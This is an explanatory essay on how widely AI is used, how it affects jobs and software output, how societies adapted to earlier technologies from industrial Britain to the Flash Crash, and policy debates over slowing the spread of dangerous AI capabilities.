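Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. The gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries has narrowed. Indonesia got steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, but Vietnam got computers only 11 years after the United States. The gap in intensity of use, however, has widened. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies and links low intensity to barriers that firms face in adopting them. If AI follows this pattern, its quick arrival everywhere will be a poor guide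 to how much firms use it.

### Who uses AI, and how much

In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The personal computer had reached only 20% of adults within three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was also an expensive purchase, so adopting one took more commitment than using generative AI.

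Figures for 2026 vary widely, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the bureau's latest figure in December. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks what employees say about their own use. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and counts self-employed people and gig workers as workers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), produced for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations.

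| What the figure measures | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US workplaces that use AI in any business function | 25% | Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg |
| US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup |
| US workers who use AI for work at least once a month | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup |
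| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week | 9% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who say AI has added anything to operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its effect significant | 6% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

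The surveys of workers agree quite well after accounting for their thresholds. The two figures for organisations, 25% and 89%, differ mainly because of who answered. In the Census figure, a corner shop counts as much as a large hospital. In McKinsey's survey, more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, and many were top executives. Larger firms use AI more. In spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reported rates of 35.3% for firms with more than 250 employees and 21.5% for those with 20 to 49.

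Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported that 13% of employees used AI daily in February, up three percentage points in six months. At that rate, half of all employees would be using it daily in about six years, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. Businesses' use of AI has also exceeded their own expectations, with the latest Census figure 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

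Deeper changes to work are rarer. Among employees whose organisations have introduced AI, 65% told Gallup in May that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. The 9% of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

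Profits show the same gap between individuals and organisations. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive. The share who see any effect on operating profit has not changed in a year, although the share whose organisations are scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. The few organisations with large gains tend to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, as David's account would suggest. The redesign may not have caused the gains, since well-run firms might be better both at redesigning work and at profiting from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that in March 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

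### More code, but not as much more software

Programming is a good place to look for larger effects, because technology workers are the heaviest users of AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. A determined employer can evidently change working habits quite quickly. But developers under orders to produce more can split one large change into several small ones, so the count may overstate how much more they achieved.

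Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Some of the extra work may have made the releases better without increasing their number. The rest may be waiting for people to review it, test it or decide whether anybody wants it. Either way, measuring AI's effect by the amount of code would greatly overestimate how much more software people were getting.

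### How workers adjust

Employers still attribute few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. The count covers only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and posts left unfilled. Goldman's own modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The number of announced cuts also varies widely from month to month. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 in May but only 1,265 in October.

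The recent calm may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Firms could therefore adopt AI gradually for years and then cut many jobs in a single recession.

Call centres are an early example of where displaced workers go. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These new jobs may be exposed to AI too.

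Some workers can change jobs much more easily than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre scored occupations on characteristics that help people through a job loss, such as savings and transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median scores. Another 6.1 million were in occupations with low scores, concentrated in clerical and administrative work. Help offered to all workers exposed to AI would therefore go mostly to people who are relatively able to cope with losing a job.

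The effects also differ by age. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that displaced workers aged 35 and older are hit hardest, with job searches taking about five weeks longer. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites Stanford research that found an employment shortfall of about 19% among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations. The two findings are compatible if older workers struggle to replace lost jobs while younger ones struggle to get a first job.

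### Where adoption is fast

Personal agents, which use a person's accounts to act on their behalf, spread quickly in 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent within a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. In December, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots can send emails and make purchases through any account a user connects.

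In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) still considers the overall pattern of AI adoption normal, even boring. Most people wait until early adopters have shown that a tool is useful, and they abandon tools that don't work for them. Some of Muse's 10 million users will presumably abandon it too. But light use is less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because the risk starts when a person connects an email or bank account, even if the agent then does very little.

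Individuals can connect an account without reorganising anything. AI companies, which use their own models to write software and do research, also avoid many of the delays that other firms face. Vinsel notes that managers may also impose a tool on workers who would not have chosen it.

Rapid adoption is more worrying in critical infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They say AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications. A faulty model at a bank may only send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility can cut off power or water. AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either AI or infrastructure could spread to the other.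 As AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who could run these systems if it fails.

Pendleton and colleagues compare AI adoption to the way utilities connected their systems to the internet, a gradual process that began in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Slow adoption can therefore still be unsafe if safeguards come even more slowly. The researchers want operators and governments to act now, because changes will become much more expensive once the systems depend on AI.

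This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will stay slow wherever errors are dangerous. The prediction is most plausible where a regulator demands evidence before a product is used, as with medical devices. Pendleton and colleagues see few such safeguards for AI in infrastructure, and without them the speed of adoption depends on how cautious each operator is.

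### What slow adoption buys

Slow adoption gives labour markets more time to adjust. Goldman's Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace 15 million American workers, according to the Miami Herald. If this took ten years, Briggs would expect it to add less than one percentage point to unemployment in any single year, but the effect would be much worse if the losses came early. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million is 125,000 workers a month, more than eleven times Goldman's June estimate of net losses. The comparison is rough because many displaced workers would find new jobs. Current figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the labour market would cope with full adoption, even if it were gradual.

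Slow adoption also delays the benefits. Crocker's manufacturers reported large gains from electric drive in 1901, but most factories went without those gains for another two decades. A hospital that waits ten years to adopt a reliable diagnostic tool harms patients whom the tool would have helped, though this harm is much harder to see than the harm from a tool like Epic's.

Slow adoption gives no extra time to prepare for deliberate misuse, because it delays defenders but not attackers. Small organisations may be the most exposed. Growth in AI use has slowed among US workplaces with fewer than ten employees, and a clinic or water company of that size can face the same attackers as a large one.

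## How did societies adapt to earlier disruptive technologies?

Factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and laws and customs can take even longer to adjust to a new technology. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the laws, habits and beliefs that people develop for living with it. He argued that machines usually change first, and that people then live for years under rules that suited the old ones.

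His main example was compensation for workplace accidents in the United States. An injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which was tolerable when people worked with hand tools and few were badly hurt. As industry grew, courts accepted three defences that made such cases very hard to win: the worker had taken on the job's ordinary risks, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Forty-two states brought in schemes between 1910 and 1921 that paid injured workers almost automatically.

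To measure how late workers' compensation laws came, Ogburn had to decide when they were first needed. Nobody had counted accidents in 1870, so he took a later rate of about one death a year per thousand industrial workers and applied it to the 3.5 million men then working in industry, trade and transport. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was enough to justify compensation. He concluded that the law had lagged by about half a century, from 1850–70 to 1915. Germany had acted in the 1880s, so having factories did not make the delay unavoidable.

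The weak point in measuring cultural lag, the delay between a new technology and society's adjustment to it, is the starting date, which depends on when the analyst thinks people should have acted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts how critics attacked the concept as subjective, and how the concept let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. Lawyers who write about the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to trail technology, face the same difficulty.

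### Six cases and their delays

The table applies Ogburn's method to six later or larger cases. Industrial Britain has three rows because wages, factory labour and urban health improved at different times. The starting dates are debatable. For cars, the table starts the count in the first year when more than 10,000 Americans died on the roads. Starting from the first year with 1,000 deaths would add nine years to the lag.

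| Case | Large harm | Effective response | Lag | Main trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages in industrial Britain | About 1800 | About 1840, mostly unplanned | 40 years | Growth of capital |
| Factory labour in Britain | By 1802, the first factory act | 1833, the first inspectors | 31 years | Reform campaigns |
| Disease in British towns | About 1820 | 1875, compulsory sanitary law | 55 years | Cholera, then a wider vote |
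| Cars in the United States | 1918 | 1966, federal safety laws | 48 years | A book, hearings and public anger |
| Smoking in Britain | By 1947 | 1970s, lasting fall in smoking | About 25 years | Medical research |
| Computer worms | 2000 | About 2004 | About 4 years | Repeated outbreaks |
| Year 2000 date bug | 1 January 2000 | About 1996–99 | None | A fixed deadline |
| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010 | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | The crash itself |

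### Wages, factories and sewers in industrial Britain

In 1845 the German socialist Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that the data largely support his claim. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

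Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of this income. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. On this account, workers' pay recovered without any deliberate response, so the case is poor evidence that societies solve such problems by acting on them.

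*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes part of this account. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, whereas Crafts estimates that it rose to 60.2%. Both use the same money wages, but Allen adjusted them for the cost of living, while Crafts, who had newer data, compared them with the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts concludes that slow productivity growth was the main problem and warns economists against treating the period as a precedent for AI taking income from workers.

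The two disagree more about who got the gains than about how long workers waited to benefit. Even in Crafts's tables, the buying power of workers' earnings rose by only 11.6% in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts considers this a good result for a period of such rapid population growth, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by about a quarter. Other historians are more optimistic, with two rival series putting the rise between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

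In 1831, Parliament limited under-18s in cotton mills to 12 hours of work a day, but the act, like earlier ones on factory labour, had no means of enforcement. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, campaigners compared the treatment of mill children with slavery, and the fight over political reform strengthened their cause. The 1833 act barred children under nine from textile mills and limited those under 13 to eight hours a day. It created only four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, so owners widely evaded it. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* describes further laws in the 1840s and stricter enforcement as the century went on, but still no rules protecting adult men.

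Improving health in the towns took longer. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that living conditions were worse in towns than in the countryside, and proposed drains and sewers paid for by local taxes. Parliament did not pass a law until 1848, when cholera was sweeping Europe. The outbreak killed 53,000 people, according to Newcastle University's *Government intervention*. According to the Health Foundation's *Public Health Act 1848 and the General Board of Health*, the law let local boards clean up their towns but did not oblige them to. Its opponents, who feared for personal freedoms or represented business interests, objected to the growth of central power. In 1867 working-class men in towns gained the vote. According to Newcastle University's *Public Health Reforms*, this made politicians answerable to people who lived in the slums. In 1875 a new act replaced the voluntary measures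 with compulsory ones.

Historians disagree about how much harm the delay caused. Life expectancy in England and Wales stopped rising around 1820 and stayed flat until the 1870s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney blame fast-growing industrial towns that refused to spend on infrastructure, and estimate life expectancy in the largest towns at only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, Davenport (2020) finds that deaths of young children also rose in rural areas and in other countries, as scarlet fever was becoming deadlier. If she is right, better-run towns could have prevented only some of these deaths.

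The evidence is better on what happened once towns did spend. In *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, Chapman (2017) compared town councils' debts, taken on mostly for works such as water, sewers and streets, with local death rates. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s Hull was spending about twice as much per person on sanitation as Sunderland, and its people lived three years longer. Chapman's estimates attribute between 22% and 60% of the fall in mortality across all towns to such investment. The lower estimates probably understate the effect, because unhealthy towns had more reason to invest. The higher ones correct for this using each town's past investment, and are right only if that past investment affected health solely through the later stock of infrastructure.

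### Cars and cigarettes

Driving in America became much safer per mile long before the federal government regulated car design. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) reports that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell 80%, from 24.08 in 1921 to 4.92 in 1961. Yearly deaths nearly tripled over the same period, from 13,253 to 36,285, because people drove so much more. Whether adaptation succeeded therefore depends on whether it is judged by the risk of each journey or by total deaths.

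According to the Federal Highway Administration, President Harry Truman told a safety conference in 1946 that Congress was not yet ready to interfere in what it saw as the states' business, but that Washington could not "stand idly by" if road deaths went unchecked. The federal government did not step in for another twenty years. Carmakers supported better roads and better driving, and for a long time most safety work concentrated on those. In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of the cars, and Senate hearings drew attention to the issue. The following year the Senate passed a vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to none and the House by 371 to none. The final law was much stricter than the administration's first draft, according to the University of Delaware Library. President Lyndon Johnson (1966), in *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle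 Safety*, noted that 614 people had died on American roads over the Labor Day weekend, compared with 29 American servicemen in Vietnam.

The death rate per mile fell by 9% in the ten years before the law and by 41% in the ten years after it. Some of that improvement had other causes, such as the lower speed limits that followed the 1973 oil crisis. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The yearly number grew from 115 in 1960, when few people wore even a lap belt, to 27,621 in 2012. The death rate has kept falling, to an estimated 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

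About 1.49 million people died on American roads between 1900 and 1965, and no law could have prevented all of those deaths. At the 2024 death rate, about 11,000 people would have died in the traffic of 1966 instead of 50,894, but much of the technology behind the 2024 rate did not exist in 1966. The number of avoidable deaths is therefore unknown, though it must be large.

It was hard to see that smoking was harmful at all, because lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and doctors at first suspected causes such as car exhaust and tarred roads. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that heavy smoking was much more common among lung cancer patients than among other patients. American tobacco companies replied in 1954 with newspaper advertisements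 that questioned such research and promised to fund more.

Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and packets carried health warnings from 1971. In 1974, 45% of British adults still smoked. By 2023, about 12% did. Each smoker had to give up an addictive habit, and governments were reluctant to lose the tax revenue. The American Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million premature deaths in the United States to smoking since 1964, when the office first reported on the subject. Some of those people were already ill in 1964, but most of the deaths came after the government had publicly accepted the cause.

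### Worms, the date bug and the Flash Crash

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without the owners' help. In the early 2000s, worms and similar attacks did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

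Software companies therefore had to change how fixes reached users as well as how programmers wrote code. Microsoft began releasing fixes on a regular monthly schedule in 2003, and in 2004 it issued a version of Windows that blocked most unrequested connections by default. Developers came to rely on automated testing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program vast numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, these tools found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders benefited more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, spread later. Google introduced one in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013.

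Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. The transition was also incomplete, because many hospitals had not adapted even after the software industry had. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

The year 2000 bug is the only one of the six cases in which most of the work came before the harm. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. A few programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. In 1998 Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their readiness. The US Commerce Department estimated total American spending at about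 $100 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The value of the Y2K repairs is hard to judge because countries that started late and spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. They may have benefited from software that others had already fixed, or relied less on computers. Some of the $100 billion was probably unnecessary, but nobody could have known in 1998 which part.

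The quickest response came after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and on 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approved automatic pauses in trading of any large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC could model these pauses on the market-wide halts that American exchanges had introduced after the crash of 1987.

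The SEC introduced trading pauses before anyone had settled the cause of the 2010 flash crash. Its joint report with the futures regulator, published that September, emphasised one fund's large automated sale, while prosecutors later blamed a trader in London who had placed orders he meant to cancel. A pause works against a sudden fall whatever started it. However, on 24 August 2015 a later version of the rule produced nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to price the funds that held the halted shares.

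### What made some responses fast?

Visible harm seems to help societies adapt, but it was not enough for road safety. Although everyone knew that crashes killed people, Americans disagreed for decades about whether drivers or cars were to blame. While attention stayed on drivers, nobody required carmakers to do much. Smoking had both problems, because the harm was slow to appear and the industry disputed its cause.

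Adaptation also depends on how many people have to change what they do. The United States had 101 million licensed drivers in 1966 but only four large carmakers, so a rule about cars could improve safety where appeals to drivers had not. Microsoft similarly changed the default settings in Windows instead of waiting for each owner to become more careful. In Victorian England, by contrast, about 900 towns each decided how much to spend on sewers. The date bug is a partial exception because a fixed deadline made up for the number of people involved, even though almost every large organisation had to check its own systems.

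Ogburn suggested that adaptation is also delayed because often one group suffers while another has to make the change. Factory children could not vote, and neither could most people in the slums until 1867. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the SEC already existed to protect the investors who lost money, and the exchanges had their own reasons to want order restored.

The fast cases in the table are also the most recent and the narrowest, and engineers could fix them largely by changing software. Institutions may have become quicker, or a faulty trading rule may be easier to correct than a city without sewers, and eight cases are too few to tell which. AI could cause both narrow problems and broad ones. If an AI system disrupted a stock exchange, the regulator could probably respond within weeks, as it did in 2010. A shortage of first jobs for young people would be more like Engels' pause,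 because thousands of employers would contribute to it and no agency would be clearly responsible.

### Does the record show that societies adapt?

Bernardi and colleagues write that societies typically adapt to the risks of new technologies over time, citing road deaths and smoking in Britain. The six cases support this if "over time" can mean half a century. But there are reasons to give this record less weight when applying it to AI.

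People looking for historical examples of adaptation tend to choose cases that have been resolved. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. A study in The Lancet attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to resistant bacteria. The harm is large and its cause is well understood, but no country has solved the problem, so a list of technologies that societies successfully adapted to will leave out antibiotics.

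Survivorship bias is a more extreme version of this problem, because only societies that survived their technologies can write their history. Suppose that each of ten past inventions had a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%, but every historian in a surviving world would find ten successes out of ten. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from their own survival. The bias does not affect the figures for road deaths themselves, only inferences from them to disasters that would leave no survivors. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are better evidence about such disasters than a list of past recoveries.

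Some people also lost even where adaptation succeeded on average. A child who entered a mill in 1800 would have been middle-aged before real wages began to rise steadily, if Allen's dates are right. Britain had roughly 240,000 hand-loom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Higher factory wages in the 1880s did not help the weavers whom the power loom had ruined. Whether Britain adapted well therefore depends partly on whether one thinks gains to grandchildren make up for losses to their grandparents. The same question would arise if AI raised incomes only after displacing a generation of workers.

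### Harms too large to learn from

In all the slow cases, people learned from repeated failures. Road accidents killed tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, but they did not threaten the country's survival, so it could still respond with a law in 1966. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology left no chance to learn this way. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

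Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Building them takes scarce uranium or plutonium and a large industrial effort, which has allowed a few governments to keep control of them. Physicists did not know in advance that it would be this hard. Suppose they had instead discovered a way to make a nuclear explosion in a kitchen from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city and would be able to, and they would destroy cities faster than legislators could respond.

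Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. At present, he argues, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and human motives vary enough that somebody will always want to cause such devastation. His remedies include much stronger global governance and, in the extreme case, surveillance of everyone at all times. He doesn't claim to have shown that a technology that would by default devastate civilisation is there to be discovered, only that nobody has good grounds for being confident that it isn't.

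Someone who favours adaptation can reply to Bostrom that how much damage a technology does depends on the society that receives it. A new virus is much more dangerous in a country that can't detect outbreaks than in one with early warning, clean indoor air and quick vaccine production. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at each step. On this view, inventions also supply defences, and a society that keeps inventing may be safer than one that stops. Bostrom's strongest remedy, surveillance of everyone, carries its own risk of an irreversible disaster, since a government with that power might be impossible to remove.

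This reply works if defences are possible and people build them in time. There may be no defence at all against the kitchen bomb, and one such technology is enough for Bostrom's argument. Defences are possible against other threats, such as engineered diseases, but a society has to build them before the first attack, without the deaths that eventually moved Parliament and Congress to act. People did something similar in only one of the six cases, the date bug, and the engineers who fixed it knew exactly what would fail and on which day.

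## How much time do defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads?

Researchers can often foresee that a dangerous AI capability will become widely available, but unlike engineers preparing for the year 2000 bug, they can't name the date. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed that governments make the most of this warning time, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists permanently.

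### Why a fixed danger gets cheaper

Toner agrees with the usual argument for strict controls that AI may make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people would use it to do so, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that permanent nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk, because any given level of performance gets cheaper to match even as the best model in the world gets more expensive to train. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

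Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets, the most capable models at any given time, from fixed-capability targets, a set level of skill such as being able to help a novice attack the electricity grid. Governments can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, but misuse depends on fixed capability, because a model that can help with such an attack stays just as dangerous after better models appear. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

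Prices in 2026 fit her account. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what two models cost to run on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar skill released five months later, cost $0.28 at its developer's advertised price, about 45 times less.

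Published models also make a capability spread more abruptly than falling training costs suggest. Once one developer publishes a capable model's parameters, criminals can use it without waiting until they can afford to train their own. How long defenders have therefore depends heavily on when the first capable developer is willing to publish.

### Two ways to gain time

The buffer runs from the first clear warning to wide availability. Toner favours lengthening it at both ends, with better forecasting to bring the warning forward and limited, targeted delay to postpone wide availability. Companies already keep their newest models private, and openly available equivalents follow months or years later, which she considers valuable friction. As an example of better forecasting, trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology can give a warning before any model poses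 a serious threat. OpenAI announced in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Suppose a private model gains a dangerous skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. Defenders who start work in January have six months. A clear forecast the previous July would give them twelve, and so would delaying the open release by another six months. Unlike the forecast, the delay would also hold back the model's good uses. But a forecast helps only if people believe the warning and act on it, which many victims of the Slammer worm had failed to do.

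Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI tools into widely used defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She admits that the time may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no time to prepare. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

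### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. The paper proposes three measures, each with a precedent in the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

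Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track uranium, with inventories, checks on shipments and chips that can report their location. Developers would guard the parameters of their best models against theft and build in safeguards that detect and stop malicious use, as companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rival powers could cooperate on this, because every state has an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists.

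China has shown some sign of that shared interest. In October 2026, it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. But an export ban can also preserve an advantage over rivals, so the proposal is weak evidence that Beijing wants to keep these tools from terrorists everywhere.

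Toner agrees that chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, tracking large chip shipments or guarding servers against theft can't keep people from getting the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Chip tracking, server security and safeguards therefore all depend on developers not publishing dangerous models, so the practical dispute is largely about whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

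Part of the dispute may be over what "nonproliferation" means. Toner finds that many of its advocates, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. They expect AI to progress so fast that a longer policy would be pointless, or they worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorists. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues, however, mean a lasting regime.

### What nuclear and encryption controls suggest

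In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that lasting controls on AI would be infeasible. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is very hard to do without. They think AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

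They also call nonproliferation brittle. It relies on one chokepoint, so a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. Their remaining objection is that it concentrates power. Unlike the nuclear regime, it would need rebuilding every few years as capabilities became cheaper, and a government determined to contain them would have to go further, from licensing models to banning open-weight ones and perhaps restricting where researchers may work.

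Kapoor and Narayanan see a precedent in encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring all such software to give it access to private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The encryption case is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software, but weaker evidence that they should not try, because encryption mainly protects people. If the software had been a tool for breaking into bank accounts, the failure of the controls would have been a disaster. The nuclear comparison also supports controls more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them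 today. The controls did not stop every country, but they delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades.

Controls on AI might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only months, but the best answer to Kapoor and Narayanan is that even a short delay is worth having if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with similar skills and weak safeguards was openly available five months later. Defenders gained less than the number of flaws suggests, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it. But without the delay, criminals could have searched the same software from the first day.

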